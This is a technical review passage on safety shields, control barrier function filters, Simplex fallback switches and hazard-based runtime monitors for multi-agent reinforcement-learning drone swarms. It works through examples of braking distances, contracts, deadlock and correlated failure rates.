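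In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) removed the need for messages during flight by splitting a finished central shield into one shield per agent. For each state, their program starts with a single safe joint action and adds individual actions one at a time. It keeps an action only if every combination it creates is safe and every agent can still work out the shield's next state by itself.

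For the two drones on either side of cell 4, the program might start by allowing each only to stay. It can then add "left" and "right" for A, since B can only stay. It can add "right" for B but not "left", because A might move right at the same time. A ends up with three actions and B with two, which allows six of the eight safe combinations. A has right of way only because the program considered it first.

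In Melcer and colleagues' tests with two agents on a grid, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions out of 25, and the split shields allowed 22.07. This average loss is small, but it covers all relative positions, and the split shields are strictest when the agents are close together. Splitting the shield solves the radio problem but doesn't reduce the calculation, because the method still starts from a central shield. Even for two agents, that shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed the redundant ones.

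### Promises between drones

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by giving each agent its own shield, which relies on guarantees from other agents. They tested this on a line of cars that must neither collide nor fall 200 metres or more behind one another. A car cannot guarantee this alone, because it can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and once hit, it stops and can no longer control the gap in front. If it can assume that the car behind will never hit it, it only has to control the gap in front.

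The promises have to follow an order. The car at the back has no car behind it, so it needs no promise. Each other car relies on the one behind it. This order prevents circular reasoning, in which two cars each behave safely only because they assume the other will.

Brorholt and colleagues found that a central shield for three cars was too slow to build when the maximum gap between cars was 200 metres. With the maximum reduced to 50 metres, it took 78 minutes to build, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. With the full 200 metres, they built one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. They saw no safety violations when they tested the learned driving.

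Cars in a line have an obvious order, but drones have neighbours on every side. Engineers could number the drones and make each one avoid all those with lower numbers. Drone 10 would then have to avoid nine others that don't have to make room for it, and might be left with no safe action. The proof by Brorholt and colleagues applies only if a shield exists for every agent, so it doesn't rule this out. The engineers also have to write the promises, which the paper calls "an art".

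*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the fixed order and uses a program to search for the promises. A contract is a set of promises, one per agent. The program checks that the promises together imply the team's rule. It then solves a game like the one above to check that, from the start of the mission, each agent always has at least one action that keeps all the promises, whichever allowed actions the others choose. Because the program checks the whole contract at once, two agents can rely on each other's promises without unsound circular reasoning.

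A contract can allow safe combinations of actions that cautious shields block. If A and B may each move only when the move is safe whatever the other does, A can't move right and B can't move left, which leaves four of the eight safe combinations. If B promises to stay out of cell 4, A can move right again, and six combinations are available. The method of Melcer and colleagues allows the same six, but a contract could instead give B the right of way, and the learning software can try both contracts and keep the one that gives the team more reward.

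In one test problem, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third goes through. The third must always have a way back until the team reaches its goal. Without promises from the other two, either door could close at any time, so the cautious shield keeps the third agent out of both doorways. It can go through if they promise to stay on their plates. Similarly, a relay drone's promise to hold its position could let another drone fly beyond direct radio range.

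In three of the six test problems, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen rule. The search for contracts was also laborious. For one version of the car problem, the program considered 12,001 contracts and approved 22. The standard versions of the problems have only two or three controlled agents.

A contract also makes the drones depend on each other. The proof by Adalat and colleagues assumes that every agent takes only allowed actions. If the relay drone's motor fails, that drone can no longer keep to its contract, and the drone that relied on it may be unreachable. The cautious shields allow fewer actions, but they do not rely on other drones keeping to a contract.

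### When drones cannot see the whole situation

A shield must know the current state to look up the safe actions. According to *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information, which most real tasks do not allow.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a shield that keeps a list of all the situations consistent with what the agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in every one of them. In an extreme example, two agents that could observe nothing still reached their targets without colliding, because their shields held them to a fixed script of three joint moves.

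In tests on small grids with two or three agents that moved at random, between 73 and 99 per cent of runs without a shield ended in a collision. Neither of the two shields tested allowed any collisions. The cautious shield often kept the agents where they were, and all of them reached their targets in only 0.6 to 5.5 per cent of runs. The more permissive shield raised this to between 26 and 93 per cent, but in up to 41 per cent of runs it left some agent with no action that was sure to be safe. Even waiting can be unsafe if another agent might move into the same cell.

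The permissive shield ran out of safe actions far less often when agents could see farther. In tests with three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles in nine of its 16 cells, this happened in 41 per cent of runs when agents could observe one cell in each direction, and in 2 per cent when they could observe two. Testing with randomly moving agents probably makes shields look worse than they are. When Yang and Yoshida used trained agents on a smaller grid, those with the permissive shield reached their targets most often, still without collisions.

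All the methods promise the same thing, that no violation occurs within the model. They differ in what they need:

| Shield | Messages during a mission | What the guarantee depends on | Agents in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every drone's proposal, every step | One complete model of the swarm | 2 |
| Factored | Proposals, and requests to cross borders | Few drones in any block | 2–4 |
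| Decentralized | None | A finished central shield and a shared view of the state | 2 |
| Compositional | None | Promises that engineers can write and put in order | 9 cars |
| Contract-based | None | Every drone keeping its promise | 2–3 |
| Local, with partial view | None | A correct list of possible situations | 2–3 |

None of these experiments used real drones.

### Bringing back a lost drone

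Supervisory control of discrete events is a related method in which a supervisor can forbid some events, such as a move south, but not others, such as drifting in the wind. The supervisor must keep the system safe. It must also meet the extra requirement of being nonblocking, which means that the system can always still complete its task.

Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, applied this to a simulated swarm of ten drones. The map is a 5 × 5 square of zones, numbered row by row from the north-west corner. The swarm patrols zone 13 in the centre, and a no-fly zone surrounds the square. In zones 10 and 16, a drone may drift into the no-fly zone without detecting it. A fault moves one drone out of the centre, and the software has only a list of zones where that drone might be. The drone can detect borders between zones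 but can't determine which zone it is in.

The program looks for a sequence of searches and moves that is safe whichever listed zone the drone starts in and eventually leads back to the centre. When the list was zones 1 and 2, a drone that was really in zone 1 got back in 38.1 seconds. When the list also included zones 6 and 7, the same drone took 65.9 seconds because it needed extra moves to cover the other possibilities. Across all successful trials, recovery took between 16.4 and 262.5 seconds.

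When the list of possible positions was the whole top row, zones 1 to 5, the program found no solution because every direction was unsafe from at least one of them. Moving north from any of the five zones would take the drone into the no-fly zone, as would moving west from zone 1 or east from zone 5. Moving south from zone 5 would take it into the dangerous zone 10. The supervisor therefore allowed no move, and the drone stalled.

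The drones carry their own copies of the supervisors, so this method doesn't need a central checker once the calculation is done. But the software has to recalculate the plan for each new list of zones, and the work grows exponentially with the number of states and events. Burns and colleagues leave doing this on real hardware to future work. They also assume that only one drone is lost at a time, but jamming or a false GPS signal could easily affect several at once.

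### What the guarantee covers

A shield's guarantee is a mathematical statement about a model. It applies to real drones only if the model includes everything that can happen, the safety property covers the harm that matters, and the sensors give the right state. The swarm must also start in one of the safe states, because the guarantee doesn't hold from any other state.

Models are easy to get wrong. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of a model for small grid problems, and report "subtle but serious bugs" in all but the final one. A shield computed from a faulty model would still have come with a valid proof. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by the same researchers, describes a way to learn a shield without a ready-made model or safety specification. This avoids the bugs of a hand-written model, but the shield can contain errors from what it learned.

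A safety property can cover less than its name suggests. Yang and Yoshida count a collision only when two agents end a step in the same cell, so two agents in neighbouring cells can swap places without it counting as a collision. Melcer and colleagues forbid these swaps, so "zero collisions" is a stronger result in their paper.

Realistic disturbances can greatly reduce the number of joint actions the shield allows. Suppose that A and B are still two cells apart, but on a row without ends, and that a gust can push each of them one cell in any direction on top of its own move. In the worst case, the gusts bring them two cells closer. The shield therefore allows only the three of nine joint actions that move the drones at least one cell further apart, compared with eight without gusts. This may prevent two drones from working side by side when they need to, even if such a pair of gusts almost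 never occurs.

Late reports have a similar effect, because the shield has to account for every cell where a drone might be by now, and each extra cell can rule out more actions.

### Allowing a small risk

Outdoors, nearly every action has a tiny chance of causing an accident, so a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe may block most of them. Probabilistic shields instead aim to keep the chance of an accident below a limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that, in general, no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every way of flying that would have met it.

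A simplified version of their argument uses a delivery drone that meets an east wind or a west wind with equal probability. In either wind, it can take a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, or a route with no risk. The crash risk must not exceed 5 per cent per delivery. Taking the shortcut in only one of the winds carries a risk of 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent, which is acceptable, but taking it in both carries a risk of 10 per cent. On a day with an east wind, the shield can't observe what the drone would have done in a west wind. If the shield allows the shortcut in both winds, the drone can exceed the limit. If it blocks the shortcut in one of them, it interferes with a drone that would have taken it only in that wind and stayed within the limit.

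Some older probabilistic shields, called δ-shields, check each action separately, so small risks can add up. In one drone-delivery benchmark with a 20 per cent limit on accident risk, an agent that ignored safety had a 24 per cent risk. A δ-shield allowed all the agent's actions, so the risk stayed at 24 per cent. A classical shield cut the risk to zero but allowed only 21 per cent of the actions. A new shield by Heck and colleagues allowed 66 per cent of them and cut the risk to 20 per cent.

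The new shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a record of past decisions and allows each one if the worst-case risk of everything allowed so far would stay within the limit. The order matters because decisions allowed early can leave too little room under the limit for more useful ones later.

Heck and colleagues assume that the model and its probabilities are fully known, and their drone benchmarks cover only a single delivery drone. A swarm could divide the allowed risk among its drones, as with a radio budget. With a limit of 1 per cent, ten drones could have 0.1 per cent each, provided each possible accident counts against one drone's share. The total risk then stays within the limit even if the drones' risks are linked, because the chance of at least one accident is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But fixed shares may again make the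 swarm more cautious than necessary.

### Safe but stuck

Most shields guarantee only that nothing bad happens, which a swarm can often achieve by doing nothing. Suppose drones A and B need to pass each other in a corridor one cell wide, with A in cell 4 and B in cell 5. If A proposes to move right and B to move left, the shield must refuse the swap. It can keep preventing a collision this way until their batteries run out, and this would satisfy the guarantee in a model that leaves out batteries.

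Penalties for collisions cannot replace a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues increased the collision penalty for agents using one simple learning method, the agents still sometimes collided, and on two of the four maps they learned to abandon their targets to avoid the penalty.

Nonblocking supervisors address the problem directly, but only when a solution exists. Engineers could also give the right of way to whichever drone has waited longest. However, if the message giving A priority reaches A but not B, both may act as if they had priority and enter cell 4 together. Adalat and colleagues allow a change of contract only between training episodes, when everything resets. Drones in the air could instead hand over priority the way they hand over shares of a budget, with B giving up its right to the cell before A gains it.

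### Drones that come to rely on correction

Shields can also change how the drones behave. During training, a shield may replace a move that would cause a collision with a wait. If the drone isn't penalised for proposing such moves, it has little reason to stop. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues guard against this by penalising an agent when the shield changes its action, as do Melcer and colleagues. Pre-shielding never lets the agent propose an unsafe action, so the agent gets no such feedback.

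The penalties may help, but these experiments don't show how much. Melcer and colleagues trained and tested their agents with the same shield, so the absence of collisions doesn't show how the agents would behave without one. Engineers could find out by flying a trained swarm in simulation with the shield only recording the actions it would have blocked. The more often it would have blocked an action, the more the swarm depends on it.

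The difference matters most with a central shield, because the drones lose it whenever the radio link fails. Drones that have learned to depend on its corrections would then have to act without them, unless they switch to a fallback that is safe for the whole swarm. Shields on board the drones avoid this problem, as long as the drones can still sense enough to use them.

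## Correcting flight paths and falling back safely

A shield chooses from a short list of moves, but a real drone can fly at any speed and in any direction within its limits, and it needs time to slow down or turn. The checker therefore has to act early enough to stop two drones from getting too close, and its correction must not endanger the other drones.

### The last moment to brake

A swarm's state is recoverable if the fallback can keep every drone safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) contrasts recoverable states with admissible ones, in which no drone is currently breaking a rule. Two drones can be in an admissible state even when they can no longer avoid colliding.

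Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, a distance d apart, and the gap closes at speed v. If each can brake at a, the closing speed falls by 2a every second and reaches zero after v/(2a) seconds. The average closing speed during that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v/2 × v/(2a) = v²/(4a). To stay at least D apart, the drones therefore need

d − v²/(4a) ≥ D

If two drones fly straight towards each other at 10 m/s and each can brake at 5 m/s², each needs 10 metres to stop, so the gap between them shrinks by 20 metres. To stay at least five metres apart, they must start braking when they are at least 25 metres apart. At 24 metres they have not yet broken the rule, but even if both brake as hard as they can, they will stop only four metres apart.

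This condition assumes that both drones respond. If only one does, it has to stop and then back away at 10 m/s to match the other's speed. The gap between them shrinks by 40 metres in that time, so the drone has to start braking when they are 45 metres apart.

The condition also depends on what the fallback does. Suppose drone A is flying at 10 m/s behind drone B, which is flying at 4 m/s in the same direction. The closing speed is 6 m/s, and the formula gives a braking distance of 1.8 metres, assuming that B speeds up while A slows down. If the fallback is for both drones to stop, A needs 10 metres and B needs 1.6, so the gap shrinks by 8.4 metres. The drones would then have to start 13.4 metres apart, rather than the 6.8 metres given by the formula.

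### Finding the nearest safe command

A safety filter needs a number that tells it how close the drones are to an unrecoverable state. Engineers use a function h, called a control barrier function, which is positive in recoverable states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Mehmood and colleagues get theirs by rearranging the braking condition:

h = √(4a(d − D)) − v

The square root is the highest closing speed at which the drones could still stop in time, and h is how far their actual closing speed is below that limit. For the two drones flying head-on, 30 metres apart, the limit is 22.4 m/s and the closing speed is 20 m/s, so h is 2.4 m/s.

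The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. When h reaches zero, its rate of change can't be negative, so h can't fall below zero. If the drones start in a recoverable state and every command meets this condition, their state stays recoverable.

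Many commands may meet the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the drone's own software wanted. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, write this as an optimisation:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to (rate of change of hᵢ) + α(hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every rule i

In this formula, u_des is the desired command and u is the command the filter sends, which must also stay within the motors' limits. If the desired command already meets every condition, the filter sends it unchanged.

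For example, suppose a drone that can change its velocity almost instantly must stay at least five metres from a wall. It is eight metres away, so h = 8 − 5 = 3. If γ is 1 per second, it may approach the wall at no more than 3 m/s. Its planned velocity is 10 m/s towards the wall and 4 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 3 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, because changing the sideways motion would not keep the drone further from the wall. If γ were 2 per second, the filter would allow an approach speed of 6 m/s and intervene later. Heavier or faster drones need the braking version of h because they cannot change velocity at once.

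### When the rules conflict

Each pair of drones adds a condition, so ten drones have 45. Even if each condition is easy to meet alone, it may be impossible to meet all of them at once.

Suppose drones A and C approach drone B from opposite sides, and each pair has to accelerate apart at 4 m/s². Separate filters need a division of this acceleration agreed in advance, and Mehmood and colleagues split it equally within each pair. B must then accelerate at 2 m/s² away from A and at 2 m/s² away from C, which is impossible however strong its motors are, because those directions are opposite. A central filter can choose how each pair divides the acceleration, so it can have A and C each provide the full 4 m/s² while B stays where it is.

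Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, calculate a "feasibility reserve", which compares what the conditions require with what the motors can supply. If it is negative, no command meets all the conditions. They then divide responsibility for each shared condition so that the drone with the least room to manoeuvre gets as much room as possible. In paired simulations, this cut the share of control steps without a solution from about 50 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the number of unsafe runs from 118 out of 160 to 24. The swarm was still unsafe in 15 per cent of runs, which is too many for real flights. In 94 per cent of 52 failures, the method also identified a condition that engineers could relax so that the others could be met.

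A filter must send some command even when it can't satisfy every condition. In simulations by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, the filter relaxes all the conditions about neighbours equally, by the smallest amount possible, and never orders an emergency stop. This keeps the drones moving, but the filter loses its guarantee in a dense crowd, where collisions are most likely. To keep traffic flowing, it also gives the drone nearer the goal up to three-quarters of the permitted closing speed, so that the one behind gives way.

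### One central filter or many separate ones

Dunlap and colleagues compared a central filter with separate filters on each craft, in simulations of five small spacecraft inspecting a sixth. The central filter had the position and desired command of every craft. Each separate filter had all the positions but not the other crafts' commands. The researchers ran both arrangements for 500 seconds from each of the same 2,000 starting conditions, after replacing any that already broke a rule. They counted a run as a failure if any craft became unsafe or a filter found no command that met every condition.

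The central filter succeeded from all 2,000 starts, and the separate filters succeeded from 90.95 per cent of them. One rule caused all 181 failures. It required each craft to avoid positions where turning its sensor towards another craft would also point the sensor at the Sun. The rule relied on each craft accelerating as hard as it could to comply. A craft could not do this when two such requirements conflicted, and the other craft's filters had no information about the conflict. The central filter took the conflict into account and adjusted several craft at once. When the researchers removed the rule, the separate filters also succeeded from every start.

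The central filter's advantage therefore came from resolving conflicts between rules. The separate filters prevented collisions just as well. The test was also easier than a drone flight because the craft moved at no more than 1 m/s along each axis, the filters had exact and current data, and the craft's normal controllers were switched off. In a separate 50-minute simulation with a controller designed to break the rules, both arrangements kept all five craft safe. By the formula used earlier for simulated flights, 2,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.15 per cent, but only for conditions like those tested.

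A newer comparison favours separate filters. Low, Aloor and colleagues (2026), in *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering*, simulated eight air taxis merging into one corridor. The aircraft either all took their fastest routes or adjusted their routes to arrive 10 seconds apart. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which every aircraft arrived without coming too close to another.

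| Approach to the corridor | No filter | Separate filters | Filters in order of priority | Central filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 19% | 90% | 87% | 72% |
| Spaced arrivals | 43% | 95% | 96% | 93% |

In the priority version, the aircraft settled their commands one at a time, each taking account of those already settled. The central filter spread the avoidance over all the aircraft, which caused more frequent but milder violations. With spaced arrivals, it had the lowest average share of flight time in violation, 0.044 per cent compared with 0.118 for separate filters. The safer arrangement therefore depends on whether a small violation counts as a failure. A small violation may not matter much for aircraft with a generous minimum distance, but it can mean a collision for drones that fly close together. The central filter also needed 36 to 43 milliseconds of computing time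 per aircraft at each step, about nine times as long as the separate filters.

Spacing the arrivals improved the results with every filter. One reason is that filters only react to danger, and an aircraft that swerves to avoid another can get in the way of a third, which Low and colleagues call a domino effect. A central planner could prevent much of this by spacing out the drones beforehand, and leave last-second corrections to the drones.

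Central filters have also worked on real drones in laboratories. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a ground computer that corrected the commands of a swarm of palm-sized Crazyflie drones to keep their network connected, a property that is hard to divide into local rules. The computer calculated each correction in one or two milliseconds and updated the commands 240 times a second. But cameras around the room supplied the drones' exact positions, and the drones stayed within easy radio range.

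Another approach uses the central filter only during training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes drones that trained with a central filter and then flew without any filter. In some tests, each drone used only what it could sense nearby. In 17 of 18 flights, all the drones reached their goals without touching. This approach removes the radio link and the dependence on correction, but one failure in 18 is a poor record for a system with no fallback. Such training may work best as a way to reduce how often a filter has to act.

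There is little evidence from outdoor tests. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling or checking robot swarms and found that 8 per cent included outdoor experiments and only 1 per cent flew more than three drones outdoors.

### Keeping the override on board

Mehmood and colleagues avoid the link to a central computer by giving every drone its own version of the Simplex architecture, with the switch and the fallback on board. At every control step, the switch calculates λ, the most that h could fall before the next step if the drone and its neighbour both chose the worst possible commands. It then follows two rules:

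- Switch to the fallback if h < λ for any neighbour.
- Switch back if h > mλ for every neighbour, where m is greater than 1.

The two drones flying head-on are 30 metres apart, and their control step is a tenth of a second. If both accelerated towards each other, h could fall by about 1.9 m/s in one step. Because h is 2.4 m/s, the drones keep their normal controllers. One step later they are 28 metres apart and h is about 1.4 m/s, so both switch to the fallback, three metres before the last point at which they could brake in time.

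The fallback chooses the acceleration that raises h fastest, giving most weight to the neighbours closest to danger. It satisfies half of each shared condition, so two neighbours in fallback together satisfy the whole condition. If a drone is still using its normal controller, the worst-case calculation has already shown that the next state will be recoverable. Mehmood and colleagues use this to prove that a swarm that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, even when only some drones are in fallback.

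In the main test, 15 simulated robots used a well-known set of rules to form a flock. Without the switches, robots repeatedly came closer than the two-metre minimum before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the switches, no robots came that close, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The robots spent an average of 2.47 per cent of the time in fallback. In another simulation, four robots headed for waypoints that put them on a collision course, and the switches kept them apart. Each of these results comes from a single simulated run in two dimensions.

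The proof assumes that each robot knows its neighbours' exact positions and velocities, that all robots decide at the same moment, and that the fallback always has an allowed command. But a drone caught between two others may have no allowed command, as the example with A, B and C shows, because a state can be recoverable for each pair but not for all three together.

The practical case for on-board overrides is still strong, because they don't have to wait for the radio. On Phillips and colleagues' drones, computing the box of reachable positions took about five milliseconds, while sending it by radio took several hundred. They calculated that the on-board computer could have handled messages from almost 4,000 drones, far more than the radio network could carry.

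In the first flights by Phillips and colleagues, the box calculation took up to 16 milliseconds instead of the allowed five, because the program started another round of refinement whenever any time was left. They fixed this by predicting how long the next round would take. Stopping too early leaves the boxes larger, which can cause false alarms. In one example, the boxes of two drones overlapped after one millisecond of calculation but not after 50.

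### The fallback has to be safe too

The obvious fallback for a drone with rotors is to brake and hover. If every drone does so at once, the checker can easily predict the result, because each drone's stopping path depends only on its own speed and position. The whole swarm can stop safely if no two paths come too close, but this prediction fails if some drones stop and others fly on.

Hovering also drains the battery. Phillips and colleagues' drones wait for an all-clear, and if it never comes, another rule has to land them before they run out of power.

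Aircraft that rely on wings for lift cannot hover. The air taxis that Low and colleagues simulated must fly at 30 m/s or more, so one that waits for 30 seconds covers at least 900 metres. Its fallback must be a holding pattern with enough empty air around it, and the checker must reserve that space before the aircraft needs it.

Dunlap and colleagues designed a similar fallback for spacecraft that are running low on fuel. It sends the craft into a "parking orbit" around the one it is inspecting, where it can stay without using its thrusters. The researchers kept the fuel limit out of the barrier filter because the filter needs fuel to enforce the other rules. Some of those rules can't be enforced in the parking orbit, although the craft stays clear of the one it is inspecting. Drones face the same conflict, because avoiding others uses battery power that a drone may need to get home.

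Landing is riskier for a swarm than for one drone, because drones that pick different landing spots may still cross paths as they descend. Giacomossi and colleagues propose giving each drone its own altitude for the flight home, based on its identification number. Ten drones flying at altitudes 10 metres apart would span 90 metres. This method is simple and needs no messages, but a drone may have to climb or descend through another's altitude to reach its own, and the drones still need a sequence for landing at the base.

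A drone cannot receive a fallback command from the central checker if its radio link has failed. Designers can instead make each drone need regular approval to continue, and start its fallback when approval does not arrive. A lost message then causes an unnecessary stop rather than letting a dangerous flight continue. But jamming could send every drone into fallback at once, so designers have to test the fallback with the whole swarm.

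Giacomossi and colleagues have the drones replan among themselves if they lose contact with the ground station, and have a drone return to base if it loses contact with the rest of the swarm.

Even a simple fallback can behave worse than its designers expect. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, tested one for a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They ran almost 1.2 million simulations to find the states from which the fallback could recover, and in those states the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres. When they then combined the fallback with a deliberately undertrained controller on a course with sharp corners, the robot strayed up to 0.936 metres. This was still within the limit, but further than before because the earlier simulations had not covered such sharp turns. For a swarm, the simulations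 would also have to cover how the drones are arranged around one another, and there are far more such arrangements than positions of one robot beside a path.

### Deadlock and repeated switching

Like a shield, a barrier filter can prevent collisions by stopping the drones. In the example with the wall, a drone commanded to fly straight at it, with no sideways motion, slows down as it approaches and ends up hovering five metres away. The filter picks the safe command closest to the original one, and stopping is closer to "straight ahead" than moving sideways is. Two drones that meet head-on can get stuck in the same way, even when there is plenty of room to pass.

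Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, define a deadlock for robots whose corridors cross. All the robots are stationary, all their commands are to stay that way, and none has cleared the crossing. Their central controller avoids this by giving robots a preference about who yields. For two robots, it adds this term to the cost that the filter minimises:

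u_min(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

The robots' accelerations are u₁ and u₂, and u_min is the hardest braking, a negative number. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the cost is lower when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to give way. This preference takes effect before the robots get close enough for the safety condition to matter. Robot 1 can still cross first if robot 2 is far away or has broken down.

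Rostomyan and colleagues prove that their controller prevents deadlock if its settings meet certain conditions. They also add a safety margin, because robots with limited braking cannot always meet the barrier condition exactly. The proof covers only robots in straight, fixed corridors, and they tested the controller only in simulation. Drones in open air can meet at any angle and in larger groups, which makes deadlocks harder to rule out in advance.

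Other designs let deadlocks happen and then resolve them. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) gives robots an indicator of when to start resolving a deadlock. A central checker can help by detecting when two hovering drones are waiting for each other. It can take a few seconds to decide which should move, since neither is in immediate danger.

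A drone can also switch back and forth between its normal controller and its fallback. If the normal controller caused the danger, it will probably cause it again as soon as it regains control. Repeated switching can make the flight unstable even when each controller is stable alone. When Mehmood and colleagues tested their switches on a simulated power grid, the switches kept the voltage within its limits but made it jump suddenly.

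Their remedy for drones is the number m, which makes the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching away. Jäger and colleagues instead require the robot to stay in fallback for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in their simulations. Dunlap's spacecraft stay in their parking orbit until a specified condition is met.

Waiting longer is safer for the drone itself but may be worse for the swarm. A drone that hovers for 12 seconds in a narrow gap blocks every drone behind it, and those drones may then switch to their own fallbacks. The time one robot needs to settle is therefore a poor guide to how long a drone should wait in a crowd. A central checker could decide which drone leaves fallback first, as long as each drone confirms with its own sensors that it is safe to move.

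### From aviation hazards to overrides

The methods described so far start from a rule, such as a minimum distance, whereas Giacomossi and colleagues start from the possible harm and use two aviation documents to decide what each drone's safety monitor should do. ARP4754B is a guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems. ASTM F3269-17 is a standard practice for using runtime assurance to keep an unmanned aircraft within safe limits when it contains software too complex to verify.

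One safety assessment for a search-and-rescue swarm starts with a list of hazards and a maximum rate for each. A collision involving several drones must happen less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), an uncontrolled crash of one drone less than once in 10 million (10⁻⁷), and the loss of the control link less than once in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The next step is to identify which functions could cause each hazard and how rigorously engineers must develop them, on aviation's scale from A, the strictest, to E. The safety monitor gets level B, the flight controls level C and the swarm's planning software level D.

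This lets engineers use planning software they can't fully verify, as long as the monitor can contain its errors. The monitor sorts faults into three parts of a "health vector", for navigation, propulsion and communication, and marks each part as nominal, degraded or failed. A set of contracts connects each fault to a state and an override:

| What the monitor detects | Health state | Override |
|---|---|---|
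| A motor does not turn at the commanded speed, or battery voltage is too low | Propulsion degraded | Limit the speed |
| Satellite positioning is too imprecise | Navigation failed | Land |
| The swarm's regular signal stops, or reception is too weak | Communication failed | Return to base |

Runtime assurance under the ASTM standard covers a single aircraft, which might respond to a fault by circling or ending its flight. In the swarm, the planning software also receives the health vector. It rules out agile tasks for a drone with degraded propulsion, but may still use that drone as a radio relay.

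In one example, a motor loses 40 per cent of its thrust. The monitor is supposed to detect this within 50 milliseconds and limit the drone's speed within 100. The swarm receives the alert within 200 milliseconds and reassigns the drone's tasks within 500. Until then, the drones behind it have to avoid it using their own sensors and level D software whose reaction time nobody has tested.

If an attacker jams satellite positioning over the whole area, the landing override may make every drone in the swarm land at once, when none of them has a precise position fix. The altitude corridors do not cover these landings, because they apply only to drones returning to base.

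The numerical evidence for the framework concerns the crash of a single drone. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself fails dangerously once in 100 million. If the monitor catches a share C of the computer's failures, the rate of uncontrolled crashes is about

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ per hour

To keep this below 10⁻⁷, C must be more than 0.9991, so the monitor may miss no more than nine failures in 10,000. This is a requirement for a future monitor, and only tests that deliberately introduce faults could show whether a real one meets it. The calculation assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently.

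The paper leaves out the possibility of a second failure while a damaged drone is flying home. It puts the chance of this at up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a 10-minute flight and describes that as below the limit of 10⁻⁷, although it is higher. The omission is still justified, because a second failure matters only after a first, which happens once in 10,000 hours. The combined rate is therefore about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is below the limit.

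The argument about collisions has a more serious gap. Giacomossi and colleagues allow level D planning software partly because the monitor should stop nearly all corrupted flight paths before they cause a collision. They compare the remaining risk with 10⁻⁷, the limit for a single crash, but their own limit for a collision of several drones is 10⁻⁹. If the planning software produced a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed 0.09 per cent of them, the rate would be 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the crash limit but 90 times the collision limit. To meet the collision limit, the drones' own last-second avoidance would have to prevent about 99 per cent of the remaining cases. Engineers would also still have to specify the check meant to catch these paths, because none of the three contracts compares one drone's path with another's.

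## Whether the drones and the checker fail together

Giacomossi and colleagues assumed that their monitor and the mission computer fail independently. Under that assumption, if each failed on one dangerous occasion in 1,000, both would fail on only one in a million. But joint failures can be far more common than that, because a false satellite signal can mislead the drones and the checker at the same moment, and some situations are hard for both even if they share no parts.

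### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Suppose 1 per cent of dangerous occasions are hard, perhaps because gusts throw the drones about while messages arrive late. On a hard occasion, the drones' own software and the checker each fail one time in ten, independently of each other. On all other occasions, neither fails. Each therefore fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 dangerous occasions. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

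The swarm needs the checker when the drones fail, but their failure is a sign that the occasion is hard. Once the drones have failed, the chance that the checker fails too rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote a general formula for this effect, which Littlewood and Miller derived:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

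Here p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities of systems A and B. θ_A is the probability that a system developed like A fails in a given situation, and θ_B is the same probability for a system developed like B. Their covariance across situations is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both. In the example, the covariance is 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099, which is 99 per cent of the probability that both fail.

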